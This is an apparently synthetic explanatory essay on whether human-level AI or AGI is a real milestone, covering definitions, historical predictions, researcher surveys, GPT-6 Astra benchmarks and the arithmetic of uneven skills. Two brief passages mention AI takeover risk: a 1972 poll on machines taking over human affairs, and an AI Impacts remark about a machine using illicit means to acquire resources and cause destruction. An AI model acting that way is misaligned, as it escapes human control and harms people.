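# Human-level AI as a milestone: whether it marks a real point in AI development or a mirage

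## The question, its terms and how researchers have answered it since the 1950s

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do what humans can do at least as well as they do it. Researchers have pursued it, on and off, since the 1950s. Forecasters publish dates for its arrival, and several of the largest AI companies name it, or something close to it, as their goal. Giving a date assumes that its arrival will be an event, and most people who talk this way imagine a laboratory switching on a new system and everybody being able to see that machines have matched humans.

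Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), had also expected an event of that kind. But when he launched the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

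It's hard to know how much weight to give Brockman's claim that there was no clear historic moment. He had a product to sell, and such a moment would have helped him sell it, so he had some reason not to admit that it was missing. But a milestone with no specific date is also easy to claim, because nobody can point to the day on which it failed to arrive. If he is right, much forecasting and planning aims at something that doesn't exist in the form people imagine, but he may be wrong, and the moment may still lie ahead.

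### Three terms and two kinds of mirage

The term "human-level AI" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what cost, although it sounds like a measurement. People make different assumptions about these, often without noticing.

AGI means AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks. Many writers use it as a synonym for human-level AI, and OpenAI's charter comes close to that, describing "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This definition combines breadth, independence from human direction and better performance than human workers, but a system could have one of these without the others. A program that did every office task about as well as an inexperienced intern would be very general but still worse than most of the people in the office. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly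 called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before the Astra launch (Hindustan Times, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Human parity is a much narrower claim, that a system performs as well as a stated group of humans on a stated task. In 2016 a team at Microsoft announced human parity in transcribing recorded telephone conversations, because its software got 5.9% of the words wrong, the same share as the professional transcribers in the comparison. Researchers can check such a claim, but it doesn't support conclusions about how machines and people compare in general.

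Calling human-level AI a mirage can mean that machines will never reach it, or that the target, on close inspection, isn't a single point. In the second sense, it would be like middle age, which most people reach although nobody can name the day it starts. An insurer who needs a date for middle age uses a birthday instead.

A person can hold one of these views and reject the other. The mathematician Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. He considered the goal clear enough but thought computers couldn't reach it. Brockman takes nearly the opposite position. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he also calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Earlier in 2026,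 according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman had described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected an AGI that would still be "jagged", meaning very good at some things and oddly bad at others. A percentage suits gradual progress better than a single event. Someone who names a single year for human-level AI has implicitly rejected both kinds of mirage.

### What a landmark has to do

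Sailors can steer by a lighthouse because it exists, stays in one place and looks different from other lights. Human-level AI would need at least seven properties to serve as a landmark for AI development.

1. People can define it. Two researchers looking at the same system should agree on whether it qualifies. They often wouldn't at present. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but R&D World explains that he had in mind an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.
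2. Some system occupies it. There has to be a condition of being at human level that a real machine is in at some time. A machine that is always far above people in some skills and far below them in others might pass from "worse" to "better" without ever being level.
3. Engineers can reach it, with machines and resources that could actually exist.
4. Forecasters can predict it, at least to within a span of years narrow enough to act on.
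5. Observers can recognise it when it comes, or soon afterwards. The AI researcher Toby Walsh is doubtful. He thinks the "general" in AGI probably means that there will never be a single test for it, as he told ACS (2026), for *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.
6. Something changes when it arrives that would not have changed a little earlier or a little later.
7. People can use it in plans. A ministry or a company has to be able to write "when this happens, we do that" and then follow the instruction.

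Human-level AI could pass some of these seven tests and fail others. Forecasters can't predict earthquakes, for example, but earthquakes are obvious when they happen. Historians still argue about when the Industrial Revolution began, though they agree that it changed things. The lack of a definition causes the most widespread problems, because a forecast is meaningless if the event it predicts is undefined, but even a vague milestone could mark a large change. The sections below take the seven tests in this order, after a review of how researchers have argued about several of them for seventy years, mostly without separating them.

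### Confidence, 1955 to 1972

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months. Their proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This was a strong claim about what machines could achieve, but the four said almost nothing about a level of intelligence and gave no date for matching people. They wrote about separate features of intelligence and listed problems ranging from language and neural networks to self-improvement and creativity. They hoped to make a significant advance on one or more of these problems in a summer.

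Researchers soon began predicting dates. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, and his collaborator Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The prediction was clear enough that anyone could see when it had failed and when it had come true, but it turned out to have little to do with general intelligence, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

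In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon made the broader forecast for which critics remember him, that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The forecast failed badly, but it was more careful than its reputation suggests. Simon was writing about technical capability, and in the same book he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough, irregular surroundings and in services where customers want to deal with a person. He was already distinguishing between machines that can do the work and machines that can do it more cheaply than people, a distinction that modern survey researchers had to rediscover.

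Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". His most famous prediction comes from a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach also wrote that other researchers thought the timetable too optimistic and proposed fifteen years instead, so even if the quotation is wrong, the article probably gives a fair idea of the mood at the time.

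In 1972 Donald Michie, who led machine-intelligence research in Edinburgh, polled British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. He also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called that risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in the 2010s).

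### Retreat to narrower goals

Müller and Bostrom describe 1972 and 1973 as a turning point. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. The following year, the applied mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its founders had promised. He blamed much of this on combinatorial explosion. When a program looks for a plan by trying out possibilities, the number of combinations multiplies at every step. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, it has $10^{20}$ sequences to consider. Programs that did well in a toy world of a few coloured blocks therefore failed outside it.

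The BBC then filmed Lighthill debating McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory on the proposition that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. Lighthill called it a mirage because he thought nobody would reach it, at least on a timescale worth funding. He accepted work on automating particular industrial jobs and on using computers to study the brain, but objected to the general machine that researchers hoped would join the two. McCarthy answered that this left out the main subject, the study of intelligent behaviour in its own right, whoever or whatever shows it. Lighthill's view prevailed with British funders, who cut much of their support.

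For the next twenty years most of the successful work was narrow. Teams built expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's rules for one job, such as choosing antibiotics for a blood infection. Researchers came to frown on talk of human-level AI. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) recalls several "winters" brought on by over-promising. Many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". They learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took that over. If this account is right, the silence of those decades is weak evidence about what researchers believed, because some had concluded that the goal was out of reach and others that it was unwise to mention it.

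### The goal returns, with a new name

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 talk published in 2007, McCarthy complained that the pressure to exploit what already worked had led colleagues to redefine AI in ways that left the hardest parts to humans. He contrasted chess, where the programmer knows beforehand which facts can matter, with ordinary life, where any fact might turn out to matter, as when a traveller with a good plan learns that the airport staff are on strike. For McCarthy, human-level AI meant coping with ordinary life. He was sure it would come, but he declined to give a date because it needed new ideas, and said it might take five years or five hundred.

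It was unusual to believe in human-level AI as a goal and also think its arrival couldn't be predicted. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, also believed in the goal, and he wanted a way to tell how far off it was. In 1995 he had argued that the field should return to general competence after a long period of building specialised "performance programs". Ten years later, his paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines could do. He advised building one system that people could teach the way they teach a new employee, rather than a separate system for each job.

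A younger and more marginal group wanted its own term. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were preparing a book on machines with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and asked for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but Goertzel's circle spread it. The book *Artificial General Intelligence* appeared in 2007, and the first conference under that name met in Memphis in 2008. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, in 2010.

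The label irritated people who had long worked on AI. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, complained that it belittled everyone else's research. The discarded title suggests she had a point. Describing only the work of a few dozen enthusiasts as general implies that the rest of the field has settled for something lesser, yet many of its members thought they were studying general principles of intelligence too. In Goertzel's defense, the mainstream had already faced much the same accusation from McCarthy and Nilsson, who had been in AI almost from the start.

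Mainstream researchers were slow to follow. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a fiftieth-anniversary conference, AI@50, attended by every living participant of the original meeting, a group of graduate students on American defence funding and a few theoreticians. The organisers asked the audience to vote on when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, a question that used wording from 1955. Of those who voted, 41% chose "never". The sample was small and mixed, and "every other aspect" is a very demanding standard, since a voter who thought that machines would lack feelings could choose "never" and still expect them to do all the work people do.

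Two years later, the question was respectable enough that AAAI's president commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures. Its remit included the prospect that machines would reach "human-level" abilities "along a variety of dimensions". The organisers themselves put "human-level" in quotation marks, and they treated ability as having several dimensions rather than a single scale.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2025

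By the 2020s AGI was no longer a fringe term among researchers, though they still disagreed about it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed specialists in language technology a few months before ChatGPT came out. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field, and 57% agreed that recent research had brought it significantly closer. Among those who thought AGI important, 74% saw significant progress towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not think it important.

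The best-known poll since then is in AAAI's March 2025 report. Francesca Rossi, the association's outgoing president, gathered 24 senior researchers to write the report and sent a questionnaire to the wider membership. AAAI received 475 responses. About 20% of respondents were students. Academia was the main affiliation for 67%, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

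When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Scaling up means keeping the same method and adding computing power, data and size. On another question, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI, and 23% put AGI first; respondents presumably had to choose between the two. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* also highlights these figures. TechSpot, in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, adds that 82% wanted public ownership of any AGI that private companies developed, and 70% opposed a halt to AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist.

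AAAI's question covered all current approaches to AI, but Live Science, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, reported that the 76% doubted large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The percentages may also be based on fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the percentages are based on about 150 to 260 people, who may not think like those who skipped these questions.

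The answers are also easy to overinterpret. A researcher who thinks that scaling won't produce AGI may have no opinion on whether AGI is a real point in AI development. Other parts of the same report suggest that the doubts were about the method rather than the goal. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic methods (programs that work with explicit facts and rules, the older tradition in AI) would have to supply at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning, which may help explain the pessimism about scaling. Yet 88.6% of the same group called research on human-level reasoning valuable or essential, and the chapter on embodied AI reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines that act in the physical world at human level or beyond. Similarly, the 77% were ranking two goals. They may have put AGI second because they thought it impossible, dangerous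 or a distraction from more useful work, and the percentage doesn't separate these reasons.

A smaller survey from the same winter found a similar balance of opinion, though answers differed considerably between groups of experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 27% of the AI experts agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers gave the statement about existing methods an average of 3.57, while academics and engineers averaged 2.40 or lower.

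### Since those answers

The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, so its answers are now at least a year and a half old, which is a long time in this field. Leading models have improved since then, although TechSpot wrote in its report on the poll that their performance had plateaued. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of whether a model can operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, according to Business Standard (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as Hindustan Times notes.

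On ARC-AGI-3, which drops a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when the evaluators let it keep its reasoning between moves. Human testers solve essentially all of these games. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of carrying out a whole office workflow. Business Standard reports that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, regardless of what its president believes.

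Some researchers also remain sceptical about scaling. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that scaling laws, the patterns by which more data and computing power yield better models, are empirical observations and not properties of the universe. He said he had been hearing for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem next year (reported by R&D World). He was speaking eleven months before Astra, but his general point still holds, because a trend that has continued can still stop.

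It is hard to say whether Astra counts against the 76%. OpenAI credits the model to advances in pre-training (learning from enormous quantities of text and other data), reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) and alignment (training a model to do what people intend). Laboratories were already using all three when AAAI sent out its questionnaire, so a critic of the majority can call Astra a bigger and better version of what already existed. A member of the majority can reply that the advances involved new ideas, which the majority had said were missing. The two would also have to agree on whether Astra is AGI, a term that AAAI's respondents and OpenAI's president may have understood differently.

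## Defining the level: which humans, which tasks and at what cost

Two people can agree on everything GPT-6 Astra does and still disagree about whether it is human-level. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a customer trying out a company's new human-level AI, which fails to multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people can't do these things either, so the system is human-level, as advertised. By "human" the company meant a typical person without pencil and paper, while the customer presumably expected something more like an accountant with a calculator.

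### Six choices

Typical adults are an easy standard to meet for most skilled work. Benjamin Todd points out in his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* that employers don't hire people at random, so an AI beating a randomly chosen person isn't very interesting. Experts are a more useful standard but a less stable one, because their performance depends on their tools. One of Todd's readers objected that a mathematician is far better with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software.

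A definition can also compare AI with one person or with the whole workforce. Even a very able person knows only a few trades, while a country's workforce includes translators, welders and tax lawyers. A system that matched specialists in every job would do something no human has ever done.

A definition of human-level AI must also specify whether the system has to do all human tasks or only most of them. Requiring all of them has odd results. *Human-Level AI* (2014), from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of waiters. If a few diners insist on a human waiter, AI can't compete for the whole of that job, but this would hardly matter to anything else. Requiring only most tasks avoids the problem but leaves open which tasks the system may fail at. Another of its examples is hairdressers. If AI replaced all of them with a very cheap and slightly worse service,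 machines would have taken over the trade without cutting hair as well as people do.

Many definitions cover only cognitive work, roughly work that doesn't need a body. That rules out Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

The fifth choice is between performance and learning. A new employee is often useless at first but competent after three months, while an AI might start out competent and not improve in that time. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) maps published definitions on two axes. The first runs from systems that can already do a task to systems that can learn it. The second is scope, which ranges from anything at all to the important things that humans can do.

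The last choice is the price, which many definitions leave out. With two possible answers to each of the six questions, there are 64 possible definitions. Some make little sense, but AI could still meet the sensible ones years apart.

### Any cost or human cost

Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, distinguished a machine that can do what people do at any cost from one that can do it for the price of a human. She thought the expensive machine could plausibly come years earlier but would arguably be much less exciting economically. People often imagine the two arriving together, apparently because they have never distinguished them.

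Suppose an AI does a job as well as a person for the first time, but charges $5,000 for it when the person charges $50. The AI is 100 times too expensive. If the price of that level of performance falls tenfold a year, the job costs $500 after one year and $50 after two, so the AI matches the person on cost two years after matching them on ability. More generally, if the AI starts out $r$ times as expensive as the person and its price falls by a factor of $f$ each year, the delay in years is

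$$t = \frac{\log r}{\log f}$$

If the price falls fivefold each year, the delay is about 2.9 years. If it only halves each year, the delay is about 6.6 years. Forecasters who expect exactly the same progress can therefore publish different years for the same system, because one is predicting when it will be able to do the work and the other when it will be cheap enough to hire.

Both dates are useful, but for different questions. AI Impacts recommends the "any cost" meaning for asking how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. The "human cost" meaning is relevant to questions about jobs, rapid economic growth or AI companies using AI to speed up their own research.

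AI Impacts was wary of estimating the real delay. It noted that few applications cost more than ten times what a human does, which suggests a short wait (one year, if prices fall tenfold annually). But some cost more, and an early system might also be much slower than a person.

The formula also concerns the price of a fixed level of performance. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) say in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that this price has fallen dramatically from year to year. But the newest models can be more expensive than the ones before them. GPT-6 Astra costs 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same set of tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. The first system to match people at some difficult job will probably be a new and expensive model, so a gap between the two dates is likely even while prices in general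 are falling.

Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Greg Brockman now says what matters is the cost per task and whether customers can get what they want done at the right price and speed.

### Three worked-out definitions

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid that rates systems on breadth and performance. It came from a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance has five levels: "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th), "Exceptional" (at least the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than all humans). The chess computer Deep Blue is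 Exceptional but narrow. A Competent AGI must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group changes with the task. A Competent AGI would have to write code as well as a typical programmer, translate as well as a typical translator, and meet the same standard on most other cognitive tasks. No individual can do that, so the range of skills required is already closer to a workforce's than to a person's. Morris and colleagues think this level is the best match for many existing ideas of AGI.

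They also found that people who say "AGI" can mean quite different levels. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI were describing Emerging AGI. Legg's own older definition fits Competent AGI, and OpenAI's fits Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. The team left the hardest work, writing the list of tasks, for later. They said only that the share of tasks a system must pass would be very high and probably below 100%.

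*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system scoring 100 would count as AGI.

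| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is easy to misread, because a model with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90 but forget today's work by tomorrow. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability, and on that view GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. Psychologists with no stake in AI developed the theory, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, argues that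 people who adapt human tests to machines should disclose such choices.

The zero for memory storage is also controversial. The testers switched off external tools in this domain to find out whether a model has the ability itself or compensates for lacking it. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critical essay, calls the zero unsurprising and argues that a real AGI might fail the test, since it could use its other strengths to make up for a weakness. Khoja and Hiscott accept that models can imitate long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in view, but say this isn't practical over weeks or months. Who is right depends on what the score is for. An employer may not care whether an assistant remembers a client or looks the client up, as long as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", wanted to measure cognitive ability rather than usefulness.

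Hendrycks and colleagues don't seem to have kept the scores up to date. In August 2026 their website still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, put the chance of a public model scoring above 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note he said that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

OpenAI's charter sets its standard at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues liked that this standard focuses on what a system can do and could be measured in money. But they pointed out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also worried that no one could measure a system's economic value until it was in use, and laws or customs might keep it from doing work it was capable of. "Most" is also unclear, since it could refer to occupations,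 hours worked or wages paid, and these would give different dates for reaching the standard.

| | Levels of AGI ("Competent") | Hendrycks and colleagues | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | The median skilled adult | A well-educated adult | "Humans" |
| One person or the workforce? | Nearer the workforce | One person | The workforce |
| How many tasks? | Most | All those in ten domains | Most, by economic value |
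| Physical tasks? | Not required | No | Not stated |
| Performance or learning? | Both | Both | Performance |
| At what cost? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the three sets a price, although all of them appeared after Grace had drawn her distinction.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

Astra is at least an Emerging AGI on the DeepMind grid, and may be a Competent one. Morris and colleagues still listed Competent AGI as "not yet achieved" when they revised their paper in September 2025, a year before Astra came out. That rating isn't strong evidence even about 2025 models, because the passage explaining it still described the systems of September 2023.

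Todd applied the same grid to the models of early 2026 and concluded that they fell short. He judged them still worse than almost everyone at managing tasks longer than a couple of days, visual navigation, dealing with scammers, and learning from experience over long periods. Some of his evidence soon became dated. He wrote that the best models still couldn't handle Pokémon, a children's video game, but by September Tom's Hardware was reporting that Astra can beat the puzzle game Portal in a few hours.

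Business Standard reports that Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, in the version of the test that let it keep its reasoning between moves. It also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. To place Astra on the grid, we would need to know how a median office worker does on the same tasks and on many others.

Astra probably doesn't meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. They haven't published a score for it, but if, like GPT-5, it stops learning once its training ends, it would score zero for memory storage and couldn't score above 90 overall. A developer who solved that problem could make the model meet the definition without making it any better at mathematics or office work.

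OpenAI's definition gives the least clear result. Todd takes it to mean that for almost any job, an employer would rather hire the AI than a person, and he thought the models of early 2026 clearly failed to meet it. Astra scored 41.4% on whole office workflows, so it is hard to argue that it meets the definition. Someone who counted separate tasks instead of whole jobs would have a better case that it does. According to Reporter.gr, Brockman now describes AGI as more of a mission or an intellectual idea, though OpenAI had earlier written it into contracts with investors.

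### Too vague to use

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, concluded in 2026 that people should stop using the term "AGI". She accepts other vague words, such as "love" and "justice", but calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", meaning a spread of related ideas that look like a single point from far away. When the term was new, every AI system was narrow, and "AGI" was a helpful name for something much more capable. But AI's skills have turned out to be very uneven, so it could meet some definitions of AGI long before others. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met them all at about the same time, and the differences between them might never have mattered.

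In Toner's view, the best systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'. One person may use "AGI" to mean o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with some tools attached. Another may mean AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a conscious machine that works like a brain. Toner lists claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang has since given March 2026 as the arrival date, and Brockman September. Other serious people say AGI is at least a decade away.

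Sam Altman has been harsher than Toner, calling the term AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times. Todd is less critical. He thinks the prominent definitions agree well enough to show that the models of early 2026 weren't AGI, and that insisting they were encourages people to dismiss what is still to come. But he too would prefer more precise language, so he and Toner differ mainly on how much harm the term does in the meantime.

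### Whether humans are general

Another objection is that humans are a poor model of general intelligence. Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, a standard people don't meet. Software can estimate a person's age and whether they smoke from a photograph of the retina, and work out passwords from the sound of typing. He thinks no unaided human could learn to do either.

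He also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, all the information would still arrive, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain's wiring depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Nobody has tried this, so the claim rests on LeCun's beliefs about the brain.

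Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues make a similar argument with chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claim that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

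They then judge existing definitions by whether the goal is feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and fault every one in their table. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' version inconsistent because it takes a specialised creature as its model of generality. OpenAI's definition appears in the table twice, once credited to the DeepMind team by mistake. They call it inconsistent in one entry and, because the list of tasks keeps growing, impossible to assess in the other.

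Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is an argument against a machine that is good at everything, but a much weaker one against human-level AI, because most mathematically possible problems have no pattern to learn, and the problems people care about are a small and unusual selection.

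Even if the objection succeeds, it applies only to the word "general", not to "human-level". LeCun makes this distinction in the quotation that opens Yampolskiy's paper, where he denies that there is such a thing as AGI and adds, "There may be such a thing as human-level AI." Goldfeder and colleagues object that human level is too modest a goal, since a machine could do valuable things that people can't. They may be right, but human level can still be a real point in AI development even if it is a poor final goal. Yampolskiy's definition complicates forecasting because it equates AGI with superintelligence, so a forecast of "AGI" in his sense and a forecast of human-level AI are about different events.

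### Clear from a distance

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defended vague destinations in June 2026, arguing that a destination can be clear from far off and vague on arrival, as the Bay Area is to a driver from Los Angeles. The driver knows to head north and roughly how long the trip will take. It matters only near the end whether "the Bay Area" meant San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose.

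A commenter on an internet forum had made much the same comparison in 2025. Friends planning a holiday in New York can buy plane tickets without settling which part of the city they mean, but the city's name is no help to someone already standing in Times Square. The commenter went further than Irving's comparison by taking disputes over whether AGI had arrived as a sign that it was very close. Another commenter mocked this inference by applying it to disagreements about what the Second Coming will look like. The inference doesn't follow, since people can also disagree about the meaning of something that is far away or will never happen.

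Irving's comparison works as a defence of early forecasts. Suppose the dates for the various definitions are spread over ten years. Someone in 2006 who expected AGI around 2050 could ignore the spread, because a forecast that distant was uncertain by far more than ten years. For someone in 2026 who expects AGI in 2029, the spread is more than three times as long as the wait. Even the 2.9-year gap between ability and cost in the earlier example is nearly as long as the three-year wait. The comparison therefore supports Toner's main point, and she had already said the term was useful when AGI was far away. It is a better answer to people who think the term never meant anything.

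The comparison also assumes that all forecasters are on the same road. A forecaster whose definition includes plumbing needs progress in robotics, which may come at a different speed from progress in automating office work. A driver can also look up the distance from San Jose to San Francisco, but nobody knows how many years separate the easiest definition of AGI from the hardest. If the gap is three or four years, the old forecasts were precise enough for their purpose, but if it is forty, "AGI by 2050" was already too vague in 2006.

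## Whether any system is ever at human level: uneven skills and the human range

A long time could pass between AI meeting the easiest definition of AGI and meeting the hardest, mainly because AI improves at different skills at different speeds. In the same 2015 essay in which she separated human ability from human cost, Grace argued that if an AI's skills develop independently, it will be far better than humans at many of them by the time it acquires the last. An AI in 2015 that at least matched people at everything, for example, would have been much better than them at arithmetic. The first machine with every human skill would therefore be what most people call extremely superhuman, rather than the even competitor that the term "human-level" suggests.

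If she is right, people may be waiting for a state that no system will ever be in.

### The arithmetic

Suppose we measure an AI's skill at a job by how much acceptable work it does in an hour, compared with a human worker. Skill $i$ starts $g_i$ doublings below the human rate and gains $r_i$ doublings a year, so it reaches the human rate after

$$t_i = \frac{g_i}{r_i}$$

years. The AI has matched people at everything at time $T$, the largest of these $t_i$. By then, any other skill $j$ is $r_j(T - t_j)$ doublings above the human rate.

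An imaginary AI starts 2 doublings below people at translation, 4 below at bookkeeping and 10 below at plumbing, and gains one doubling a year in each. It matches translators in year 2, bookkeepers in year 4 and plumbers in year 10. By year 10 it has had eight years of progress beyond human level in translation and six in bookkeeping, so it does $2^8 = 256$ times as much work as a human translator and $2^6 = 64$ times as much as a human bookkeeper.

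The idea of a level fails even if we average across jobs. If we average the doublings and weight the three jobs equally, the AI reaches "human level overall" after five years and four months. It is then about ten times as productive as a translator, two and a half times as productive as a bookkeeper and one twenty-fifth as productive as a plumber. Someone who gave plumbing half the weight would put the date more than a year later.

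But the argument is weaker than it may look, because year 10 is still a definite date for anyone whose definition requires all three jobs. The argument only changes what happens on that date, when a system that overtook the translators eight years earlier becomes able to do a plumber's job as well.

It also fails if the AI catches up with humans in every job at about the same time. With gaps of 9, 9.5 and 10 doublings, the AI in year 10 is only twice as productive as a translator and 1.4 times as productive as a bookkeeper, and most people would be willing to call that human level. This can happen even with very different gaps if the AI improves fastest at what it does worst. If it gained 0.2 doublings a year in translation, 0.4 in bookkeeping and 1 in plumbing, the original gaps of 2, 4 and 10 would all close in year 10.

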